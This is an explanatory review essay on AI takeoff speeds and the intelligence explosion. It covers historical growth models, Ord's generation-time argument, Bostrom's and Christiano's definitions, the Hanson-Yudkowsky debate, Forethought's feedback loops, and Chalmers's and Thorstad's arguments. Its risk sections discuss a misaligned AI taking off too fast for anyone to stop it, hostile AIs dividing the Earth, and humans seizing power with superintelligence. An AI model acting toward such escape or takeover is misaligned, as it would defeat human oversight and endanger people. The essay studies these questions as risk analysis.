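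Sandberg dates the curve's failure to about 1970, while a historian whom Gibbs interviewed says that its projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Both may be right, since a growth rate can fall for years before the total moves far from the curve. The curve failed because people chose to have fewer children, which broke the feedback loop in which extra wealth led to more people. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that such biological constraints on growth might change if machine intelligence could substitute for human labour. Machine workers might restore the feedback loop, since companies could add more of them without waiting twenty years for people to grow up.

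Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, put machines into the loop directly. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, lets *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on AI. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

Money buys artificial researchers, who help make computing cheaper. Solomonoff set *A* so that the human community alone would double *x* every four years. Combining the equations gives d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*, and the *c*² term produces what he called an "infinity point". If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and the infinity point comes after 4.62 years. It comes after 11.11 years if *R* is 0.1 and after 21.51 years if *R* is 0.01.

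Solomonoff thought the infinity was a sign that the equations break down, and expected the community's capacity to grow at least a hundredfold instead. The forecast's eleven years begin only when machines can do a computer scientist's work and ten thousand of them cost about $100 million, a hardware price he expected around 2025, so they have not run out on any reading. One of his earlier milestones, a machine that can read almost any English text, has clearly been reached, and developers got there as he recommended, through learning rather than hand-written rules. His prediction that the main bottleneck would be a general theory of problem solving has held up less well, since developers have got this far without one.

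The economist Robin Hanson doubted that history followed a single accelerating curve. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models two million years of world output as three successive exponentials: hunting, when output doubled every 224,000 years; farming, every 909 years; and industry, every 6.3 years. The model's average error is 1.7%. The best curve of von Foerster's type has an error of 10% on the same data and goes to infinity in 2004.

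Hanson calculates that if another jump of similar size comes, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and that the change could well come within a century. I would not put much weight on that doubling time.

In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) gave a range of one month to four years, and in a later version Hanson wrote of days. He extrapolated these widely varying forecasts from two or three past jumps.

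Recent growth fits neither kind of curve well. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double: 20 years up to 1960, 15 up to 1975, 20 up to 1995, and more than 20 since. On von Foerster's type of curve, those times would keep shrinking, and in Hanson's industrial mode they should by now be falling towards six years. The slowdown is weaker evidence against a further mode, because in Hanson's model a new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy. The older data are also very poor. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an EA Forum post, one researcher doubts that fancy mathematics gives more insight into them than verbal debate.

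Some of the other fits in Sandberg's review are worse. One equation for the dates of great shifts in human thought converges on 2053 but rests on five data points. The physicist Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to a list of evolutionary turning points and placed the present about halfway up it, but Kurzweil replotted the same list and found the pace doubling every decade. Sandberg warns that recent events look more dramatic than old ones, and that people who already believe in a singularity tend to try the curves that contain one. He also doubts that such historical data can support or refute an intelligence explosion, which need not continue any existing trend.

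### The time for one trip round the loop

Sandberg complained in 2010 that hardly anyone had modelled how an intelligence explosion would work. Several people have done so since, often with the power-law equation above. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) argues that this equation makes infinite growth look easier to achieve than it is.

Part of the trouble is that under the power law, every *e* above zero leads to a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve goes straight up. Ord considers the general equation d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), where *A* is some measure of an AI's capability. Climbing a small step d*A* takes a time d*A* / *f*(*A*), so the curve has an asymptote only if all those times, added up from the starting level to infinity, have a finite total. For *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, the total is infinite. Capability then grows as a double exponential, which overtakes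 every ordinary exponential but is still finite at every date, and Kurzweil preferred this form for that reason. The range of such functions is narrow, since squaring the logarithm is enough to bring the asymptote back.

It becomes much wider once the model includes the time that each improvement takes. Before a successor can contribute, an AI has to design it and somebody or something has to train it. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some positive minimum, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so *A* stays finite, however fast the gains grow.

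The earlier example with *e* = 0.5 shows the difference. If *x* grows continuously, it becomes infinite at year 40. If the gains arrive once a year, so that each year adds 0.05 · *x*¹·⁵ to *x*, then *x* is only about 134 at year 40. By year 50 it is about 500 billion, but still finite.

An asymptote requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. Solomonoff's idea gives a simple case, in which each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, all the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also approach zero, but too slowly, since their sum has no limit. Ord proves that the only other requirement is that *A* grow without bound over the rounds, which even a fixed gain per round achieves.

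Real research does not proceed in separate rounds, and a large laboratory runs many overlapping projects. Ord's result does not depend on separate rounds. If growth is continuous but its rate at each moment depends on capability a fixed time earlier, there is still no asymptote.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The quick loops probably run out of improvements if nothing else changes. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would be faster than exponential while automation shortens the loop, become a very steep exponential once the loop stops getting shorter, and level off as capability nears some ceiling.

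Sandberg's main finding, that increasing returns produce radical growth, still holds when the generation time is fixed, as the half-trillion in the example shows. But Ord undermines the further idea, also in Sandberg's overview, that such returns generally lead to infinity in finite time.

Ord also shows that a short run of data reveals little about the long-term shape of a growth curve. Suppose some measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the curve would never have an asymptote, even though the first few months look like the start of one. Some measures can also reach infinity harmlessly. For example, the average time a system works between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes. The system is then perfectly reliable at those tasks, but it may be no better at anything else.

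### How steep a curve the case for risk needs

The case for existential risk does not depend on an asymptote, or even on growth faster than exponential. Ord points out that if AI made its own development ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. Safety research, a company's deliberations and society's ability to respond might not speed up as much. Linear takeover could also be dangerous if people misjudged how close the machines were to surpassing them.

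Where the curve levels off matters more than its shape. Ord lists several ceilings that could stop an intelligence explosion well short of the limits of intelligence, including a lack of training data in some fields and the limits of silicon chips or neural networks. If the ceiling is far above human ability, ordinary exponential growth will reach it. If each system levels off at about the ability of a good human researcher, the danger has to come from the number of copies and their speed.

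## Fast or slow takeoff, in one project or many

The same growth curve for AI as a whole could result from a thousand companies improving together or from one racing ahead while the others barely improve. People who write about takeoff therefore disagree about both how long it will take and how many actors will take part. The older vocabulary tends to mix up these two questions.

### Hard and soft takeoff, and Bostrom's three speeds

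In a hard takeoff, AI goes from human level to superintelligence quickly and suddenly. In a soft takeoff, it gets there gradually. AISafety.info gives "foom" as a near-synonym for hard takeoff, perhaps after the sound of something instantly expanding. *AI Takeoff*, an article on the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, defines a hard takeoff more narrowly, as one that is abrupt, takes minutes, days or months, and is local, meaning that it happens in one place. Neither term then covers a takeoff that takes a few months but happens in many laboratories at once.

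Bostrom's 2014 book sorts takeoffs by duration alone. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives the time spans:

- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments can pass laws, negotiate treaties and train specialists, and can try something else if their first approach fails.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People can react, but mostly with the institutions they already have, since a treaty can easily take longer than that to negotiate.
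- A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days. Most people would hear about it afterwards, if at all, so everything depends on preparations made in advance.

A takeoff lasting weeks would fall between Bostrom's fast and moderate categories. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likelier than a slow one, partly because a human-level AI could make some very easy gains. It might read the whole internet, or its owners might buy far more hardware. In the discussion below the guide, one reader objects that developers would probably have used up those gains before reaching human level. This objection has held up well, since developers were already using huge amounts of text and hardware long before anything resembled superintelligence.

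### Christiano's definition

AI Impacts notes that the criteria for a takeoff having happened are generally ambiguous. Bostrom measures takeoff from "human-level" AI, but it is unclear when a system that is brilliant at mathematics and poor at running a shop reaches that level. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring the economy instead. He defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

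An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, because 1.19⁴ ≈ 2. The world economy now grows by roughly 3% a year and needs more than twenty years to double, so a takeoff that is "slow" compared with one lasting a couple of days still includes growth about six times faster than today's. If the doubling time then fell from four years to two and then to one, the three doublings would take seven years and leave the economy eight times its original size. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, quotes Christiano's comparison of such a takeoff to an Industrial Revolution running "10x-100x faster".

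Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will usually build it first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly capable one would already transform the economy and the balance of military power. Christiano concludes in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that the disagreement is mostly about what happens *before* anyone builds powerful AI. Supporters of a fast takeoff think weaker systems may change rather little until the last missing piece is in place.

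World output can be a misleading measure of takeoff speed, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains. If AI produces 1% of world output and that part quadruples every year while the rest of the economy stays flat, world output goes from 100 to 103, 115, 163 and then 355. The AI part grows at a constant rate throughout, but the definition classes this takeoff as fast because output more than doubles in the fourth year without having doubled over any four-year period before that. A takeoff could also fail to show up in world output if a laboratory kept its best systems for its own research and sold nothing they made.

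### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Christiano's definition covers only speed, and an economy that doubles in a year could have one owner or millions. Robin Hanson, the economist who modelled history as a series of growth modes, expects very fast growth but rejects a hard takeoff. According to *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, he never disputed that an AI-based economy would grow faster than today's, only that one AI system would outgrow all the others.

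Hanson and Yudkowsky debated that at length in 2008, on the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson began by asking readers whether they would believe the business plan of an imaginary company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries.

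Hanson's real-life candidate was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for thinking, including tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, never having become radically more productive than anyone else. Hanson thinks it fell short because a good tool needs a few key insights and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A single project would have to produce all of these itself, faster than the rest of the world combined. Farming and industry changed the world, but their pioneers never came close to owning it, which Hanson attributes mainly to how easily information leaked to everyone else.

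Yudkowsky's best reply is that the gain from an improvement depends on how much of the work the improved part accounts for. If a team improves by 50% a tool that accounts for 5% of its performance, the team becomes only 2.5% better, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half of its performance, the team becomes 25% better. Engelbart could make it easier to copy and paste, but he could not improve the parts of the brain that come up with good sentences and arguments. An AI that does AI research can work on its own equivalents of those parts. Yudkowsky added that human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees, so a fairly small change in design can produce an enormous change in mental ability.

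Hanson was unpersuaded, arguing that the economy already contains dozens of factors that speed one another up, and that they usually produce exponential growth. He took Yudkowsky to be predicting that one AI would grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky denied this. He expected an AI to need some years of work to reach a critical point, and wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson answered that if people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was not unheard of.

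Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again before an audience in June 2011. The question was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* records that the vote went from 45–40 for Yudkowsky to 33–32 for Hanson. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, and Hanson put little weight on the result.

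The central question is how much of what it needs a project can make for itself. On this, the history of AI since 2008 has favoured Hanson's view. Models from two different companies reached gold-medal scores at the mathematics Olympiad in the same month, as we would expect if ideas spread quickly between projects, and every leading developer depends on a long chain of suppliers for its chips. But Hanson also expected emulations of human brains to come before AI built from scratch, which looks wrong. This history also doesn't test Yudkowsky's main claim, which is about what happens once AI does most of the research. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky has since changed part of his view and now thinks ordinary improvement by human researchers may produce big enough leaps before recursive self-improvement begins.

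### When a lead becomes decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in capability large enough for one actor to dominate all others. If an actor gains one and uses it, the outcome is unipolar, with a single power that nobody can effectively resist. That power might be a government, a company or an AI. In a multipolar outcome, several powers remain, each too strong for the others to ignore. A takeoff involving many projects can still end in a unipolar outcome, because the projects may merge, agree to form a single authority or fight until one wins.

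The speed of takeoff and the number of projects involved are separate questions, but speed affects how much of an advantage a lead gives. Suppose two projects follow the same curve, with capability doubling every *T* months, and one is *L* months behind the other. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable. With a six-month lead, it is 1.4 times as capable if the doubling time is a year, 64 times if it is a month, and about 67 million times if it is a week.

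Nobody knows how large a multiple would be decisive, and being 64 times better at writing software does not by itself allow a project to defeat a navy. The United States tested an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, and did not come to rule the world. But one commenter on the 2011 debate thought four years would be a very long lead for a country with human-level AI, long enough to drive its own intelligence explosion.

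The calculation also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In 2008 Hanson listed factors that narrow the gap between competitors, including leaks, shared standards and dependence on one another's products. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work.

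### Three types of intelligence explosion

Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly argued about AI that rewrites its own software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also covers the chips that run the software. It describes three feedback loops, each with its own delay.

In the software loop, AI finds better training methods and data, developers use them to train a better model, and that model looks for the next improvements. Training a new leading model takes about three months, though fine-tuning an existing one is quicker. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research now done at companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Manufacturers then have to introduce the new designs in their factories and make a stock of chips, which takes many months. The chip production loop also needs robots, because machines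 do all the physical work, from mining raw materials to running factories. New factories take years to build.

Forethought expects companies to automate the loops in that order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies have data on how their own staff do it, whereas chip researchers often pass their knowledge from master to apprentice. Each type of explosion adds a loop to those already running.

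| Type | What AI automates | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | AI research | about 50% | 10¹² times |
| AI technology | AI research and chip research | about 75% | 10¹⁸ times |
| Full stack | Both kinds of research, plus building and running chip factories | about 90% | 10²³ times |

Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The percentages are rough judgements that ignore human obstacles such as regulation and war. They rise down the table because the later loops help the earlier ones, and because robots that build robots can multiply easily, since twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones as long as there are enough materials. The last figure assumes energy collected on Earth. Capturing all of the sun's output would add another nine orders of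 magnitude.

Even if progress from software alone stalls, a slower explosion could follow years later. In Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, a rapid software explosion slows after a thousandfold gain, and growth picks up again once the chip loops take effect. In the "gradual" scenario, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate progress, and a full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and later becomes extremely fast. In the "rapid" scenario, software improves a millionfold or more and then shortens the delays in the other two loops.

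The types also differ in who would hold power. A software explosion needs only existing chips and algorithms, so power could end up with one country or even one company, most likely in the United States. An explosion in AI technology would also depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make the chips and the machines that print them. A full-stack explosion needs mines, power stations and construction crews, which gives countries such as China and Saudi Arabia a bigger role. This is close to Hanson's argument about suppliers, except that how widely power is spread depends on which feedback loop drives the explosion. Yudkowsky's picture fits if the software loop is strong, and Hanson's fits if software improvements soon run out.

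### Placing the authors

| Time taken | One project pulls ahead | Many actors advance together |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to weeks | Bostrom's fast takeoff; Yudkowsky's most sudden version | None of these authors |
| Months to several years | Bostrom's moderate takeoff; Yudkowsky's two-year version; Forethought's software explosion | Christiano; Forethought's AI-technology explosion |
| A decade or more | None of these authors | Hanson; Tomasik; Forethought's full-stack explosion |

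Some of these placements are debatable. Bostrom's speeds refer only to time, but they are in the left-hand column because he thought a faster takeoff made a single winner more likely. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson's view as a gradual takeoff over decades or centuries, like earlier economic revolutions, though by the end the economy might double in weeks. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, expects a soft takeoff later this century, in which many sectors of society adjust together. The essay's summary gives no duration, so its row is a guess. A full-stack explosion belongs in the bottom row only if AI doesn't find a much faster way to build factories.

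The older labels conflict when applied to a takeoff that is perfectly continuous but lasts nine months. Bostrom would call it moderate. Under the LessWrong wiki's definition, it would be hard by its length but not by its shape, since nothing about it is abrupt. Christiano's definition could make it fast or slow, depending on the years *before* AI reached human level. If weaker systems had already doubled the economy over four years, the takeoff is slow, however short the final stretch. Someone who predicts a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense and someone who predicts a "fast" one in roughly Bostrom's sense may therefore be predicting the same events.

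Continuity is also limited reassurance, because a continuous takeoff can still be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away, but which you still wouldn't want to ski down. The researcher Tom Davidson predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. In a nine-month takeoff where each model takes three months to train, people would see about three generations and have only a short time to study each one before the next arrived.

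Suppose three companies share the takeoff, each a few weeks behind the next. The companies see a multipolar world, since each has two rivals, but for everyone else it looks much more like Yudkowsky's scenario, because three companies have outpaced the whole economy. Even for the companies, the world may not stay multipolar. A six-week lead gives a capability advantage of about 8% if capability doubles every year, and a factor of 64 if it doubles every week. A scenario therefore belongs in the right-hand column of the table only if there are several projects and the rest of the world stays strong enough to resist them.

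### What this means for the risk

The case for existential risk is strongest in the top left of the table, where one project takes off within days. People would have almost no time to notice that its AI is misaligned, and no other system would be strong enough to stop it, so a single mistake by one team might be enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

A slow takeoff helps a great deal if people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that people should wait until most problems appear in a substantial form before working on them, though there could be exceptions. AI would be an exception if weak systems behaved well and strong ones did not, since people who waited would wrongly conclude from the weak systems that strong ones would behave well too.

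People would also have to learn quickly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which a century of technological progress happens in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy later wrote that if the administration had been forced to decide within a day, it would have taken a quite different and much riskier course. Human thought and parliamentary schedules would not speed up with the technology, so decision-makers would be in the same position as if technology advanced at its usual rate but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

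Having many projects raises the chance that at least one will build a dangerously misaligned system. If each of ten developers independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The other developers' systems might contain it, which is the best argument for a multipolar world. But if all ten used similar training methods, their systems could go wrong in similar ways, and there might be no well-aligned AI to contain them. Powerful AIs that hold one another in check also have no particular reason to protect people. A commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* suggests that two hostile AIs, each able to kill humanity, would divide the Earth between them.

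Another commenter there describes a catastrophe with no sudden takeoff and no single winner, in which firms gradually replace all their workers with computers and robots until there are no humans left. Such a rich and competitive economy would count as a soft, multipolar takeoff. Forethought adds that the people who control superintelligence could take over and permanently disempower nearly everyone else, even if the AI did exactly what they wanted. This danger is greatest when one project pulls far ahead. Spreading AI among many developers reduces it but gives more of them the chance to build a misaligned system.

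## The argument for an intelligence explosion

The usual explanation for how a fast takeoff could happen is that AI keeps designing better AI. I. J. Good (1965) gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

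Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the passage often omit these words, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include them in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. The argument gives a reason to expect machines to become better and better designers, but not to expect them to be docile. Good still thought that human survival depended on building the machine early. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, finds similar ideas in a 1959 work by Good and in Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to outstrip people quickly and take control.

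Good's reasoning does not rule out that a machine better than people at designing machines might be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills this gap in *The Singularity*. Suppose people build machine A, which is better than they are at designing machines. A can then design a machine better than any that people could design, including A itself. The same reasoning applies to A's successor and every machine after it. The result is an endless series of improvements, but the argument so far does not establish how large they are.

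### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. (The blog Rationally Speaking (2009) had complained that he gave a talk on the argument without defining any of these.) The argument then has three premises:

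1. *Equivalence.* There will be AI before long.
2. *Extension.* If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. *Amplification.* If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is cautious compared with Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to copy what it does. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. In 2010 he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms and would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but the premise looks much more plausible now.

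The extension premise depends on whether people build the first AI with a method that is easy to improve. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers points out, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more accurately does not produce a more intelligent brain either. By contrast, developers now use machine learning, which they can extend by improving the learning algorithm or training the system for longer.

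The amplification premise is the hardest to defend. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. The thesis only has to hold until AI++ is reached. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 increases of 10% from human level are enough.

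All three premises hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or an AI+ might conclude that a smarter successor would be bad for it. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely. However, when he discussed this at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff expected their government not to prevent such AI, because doing so might let a foreign power build it first.

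Diminishing returns do not count as a defeater in Chalmers's argument, so someone who expects them must reject the amplification premise. If the term "defeater" covered every possible obstacle, his conclusion would be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, which is nearly trivial.

Chalmers also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster machines design still faster processors in less time, as in Solomonoff's halving series. Either could happen without the other: machines no smarter than a good engineer could go through a speed explosion, and each generation of machines could be smarter than the last even if each took ten years to build.

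A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion have the greatest effect when they happen together. If the first step in Solomonoff's series takes two years and each machine is also 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence exceed every finite level within four years. No physical series can continue that far, but a large gain in speed could produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion even if intelligence soon stopped increasing.

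### How the same loop explodes, continues or fades

Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its human designers, and each machine designs the next. The table gives each generation's intelligence as a multiple of the human designers', depending on whether each gain makes the next one harder, leaves it equally hard or makes it easier.

| Generation | Each gain is half the last | Each gain is the same | Each gain is twice the last |
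|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 1.21 | 1.61 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 2.6 | 5.2 million |

The first column uses Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, with gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and never exceeds 1.22. The second column shows the proportionality thesis. Every machine in all three columns designs a better one, so Good's reasoning holds equally for all of them, and we cannot use it to determine which column we are in. With any measurement error, we would not learn much from the first two generations either.

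Gains can also shrink more slowly. If each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence grows without limit, but it takes more than 600 generations to double. Shrinking gains can still add up to a large increase if the first one is large. If the first gain is 100% and each later gain is half the one before, intelligence levels off at nearly five times its starting level.

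### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks which of these patterns to expect. He calls the problem "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a system's thinking improves when it uses that thinking to improve itself. He names three possible outcomes, which correspond roughly to the three columns. In an intelligence fizzle, millions of geniuses accomplish little more than one would. In an intelligence combustion, AI adds to economic growth at a pace that gives people some chance to react. In an intelligence explosion, a single system improves itself far faster than the world around it.

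The time each return takes also matters. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes, and it was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied at the same rate, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. In this analogy, an AI's changes to its own software are the immediate neutrons and new chip factories are the late ones.

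His main evidence about the size of the returns comes from human evolution. By his rough figures, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took only 1.8 million. If each improvement had been much harder than the one before, the second step should have taken far longer. Human brains are also only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so better thinking did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size.

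The growth of the human brain is a less obvious clue. If a mutation let a brain do the same work with less energy, and extra thinking were of little use, evolution would shrink the brain. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, and the human brain now uses about 20% of the body's energy. Better mental "software" must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

Natural selection made apes more intelligent, but their intelligence did not improve natural selection itself. An AI that improves itself would use each gain in intelligence to make further gains, so Yudkowsky expects it to make the same progress at an increasing speed.

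He also describes several weaknesses in the evidence. Competition among our ancestors probably came to depend more on brains, so later steps may have been quick because selection for intelligence was stronger. Evolution selects for having descendants, which is not the same as thinking well. The history also comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, because planets where it did not evolve have no one to study their history.

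Another possibility is that the human advantage was a one-time gain. Much of the reason people reached the Moon and chimpanzees did not is language, which lets knowledge build up across millions of people and many generations. A species can cross the threshold to accumulating knowledge this way only once. Yudkowsky replies that people may be barely past that threshold, since AIs could copy complete skills to one another, whereas a human expert has to spend years teaching a student. But he accepts that the first small amount of accumulated knowledge may have been worth more than all the later improvements in passing it on.

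The evidence makes a sharp wall just below human intelligence unlikely, but it cannot show the shape of the curve above us, where evolution has left no record. Yudkowsky argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the curve turned steeply upward at exactly the human level. That seems right, but the curve could turn upward gradually, or at a point slightly above that level.

### Whether good ideas run out

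The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most direct attack on the amplification premise in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he denies that anyone has given good reason to expect very fast growth to continue from there until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this claim is extraordinary and so deserves little confidence without strong evidence.

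Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry put in far more people and money, while the productivity of its research fell eighteenfold. Replacing human researchers with AI would not make the remaining discoveries easier to find.

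That is a good reason to expect each improvement to need more work, but it does not show that the feedback loop will weaken. Chip performance doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before. Faster chips did not make the human researchers think faster. If AI did the research, and each doubling in chip performance also doubled the amount of research it could do, the research done would grow much faster than the research needed, and each doubling would take about 57% as long as the last.

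Thorstad would reject the assumption that research ability doubles along with the hardware. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

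The chess evidence is weaker than it looks. Chess programs improve through better software as well as faster hardware. Yudkowsky notes that a later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue while using about a fifth of the computing power. Chess ratings are also logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in ratings means an exponential rise in odds. More generally, Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails.

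Thorstad is more convincing about the positive arguments for amplification. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by pointing out that a fairly small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer, while an average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also conflates intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still could not have designed a computer.

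Bostrom's 2014 argument has a similar problem. He divides the effort going into improving an AI by its "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ recalcitrance.

If effort is proportional to the AI's intelligence *I* and recalcitrance stays constant, *I* grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/*I*, *I* grows at a rate proportional to *I*² and becomes infinite in a finite time. Bostrom supports the second assumption by supposing that AI systems double in capacity every 18 months under constant effort, roughly in line with Moore's Law and advances in software. But the effort behind Moore's Law was far from constant. As Thorstad says, this history suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

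He also warns about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a job becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as ever, the whole job gets only ten times faster. Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium, looks for ways around whatever is slowing it down. This helps if there are alternatives, such as better software when chips are scarce, but some jobs may have an unavoidable slow step.

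### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Some critics object to the term "intelligence", on which the whole argument relies. If people have many separate mental abilities rather than a single general one, "more intelligent than the most intelligent person" may have no clear meaning, in which case neither the extension premise nor the amplification premise can be coherently stated.

Chalmers replies by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". It needs some ability *G* that amplifies itself, so that systems with more *G* are proportionately better at creating systems with *G*. People must be able to build something with more *G* than they have. There must also be another ability *H* that people care about and that rises when *G* rises far enough. *G* might be skill at programming, and *H* might be skill at science. If these conditions hold, both abilities explode.

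This answers the complaint about vocabulary but leaves open which abilities rise together. An AI could become a superb programmer without becoming wise or good at politics. Chalmers replies that *G* need not raise *H* in the same machine, because a brilliant programmer with poor political judgement might be able to build a system with good political judgement. A runaway improvement in programming matters to the case for existential risk only if it also brings some of the abilities that confer power.

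### Bodies, experiments and physical limits

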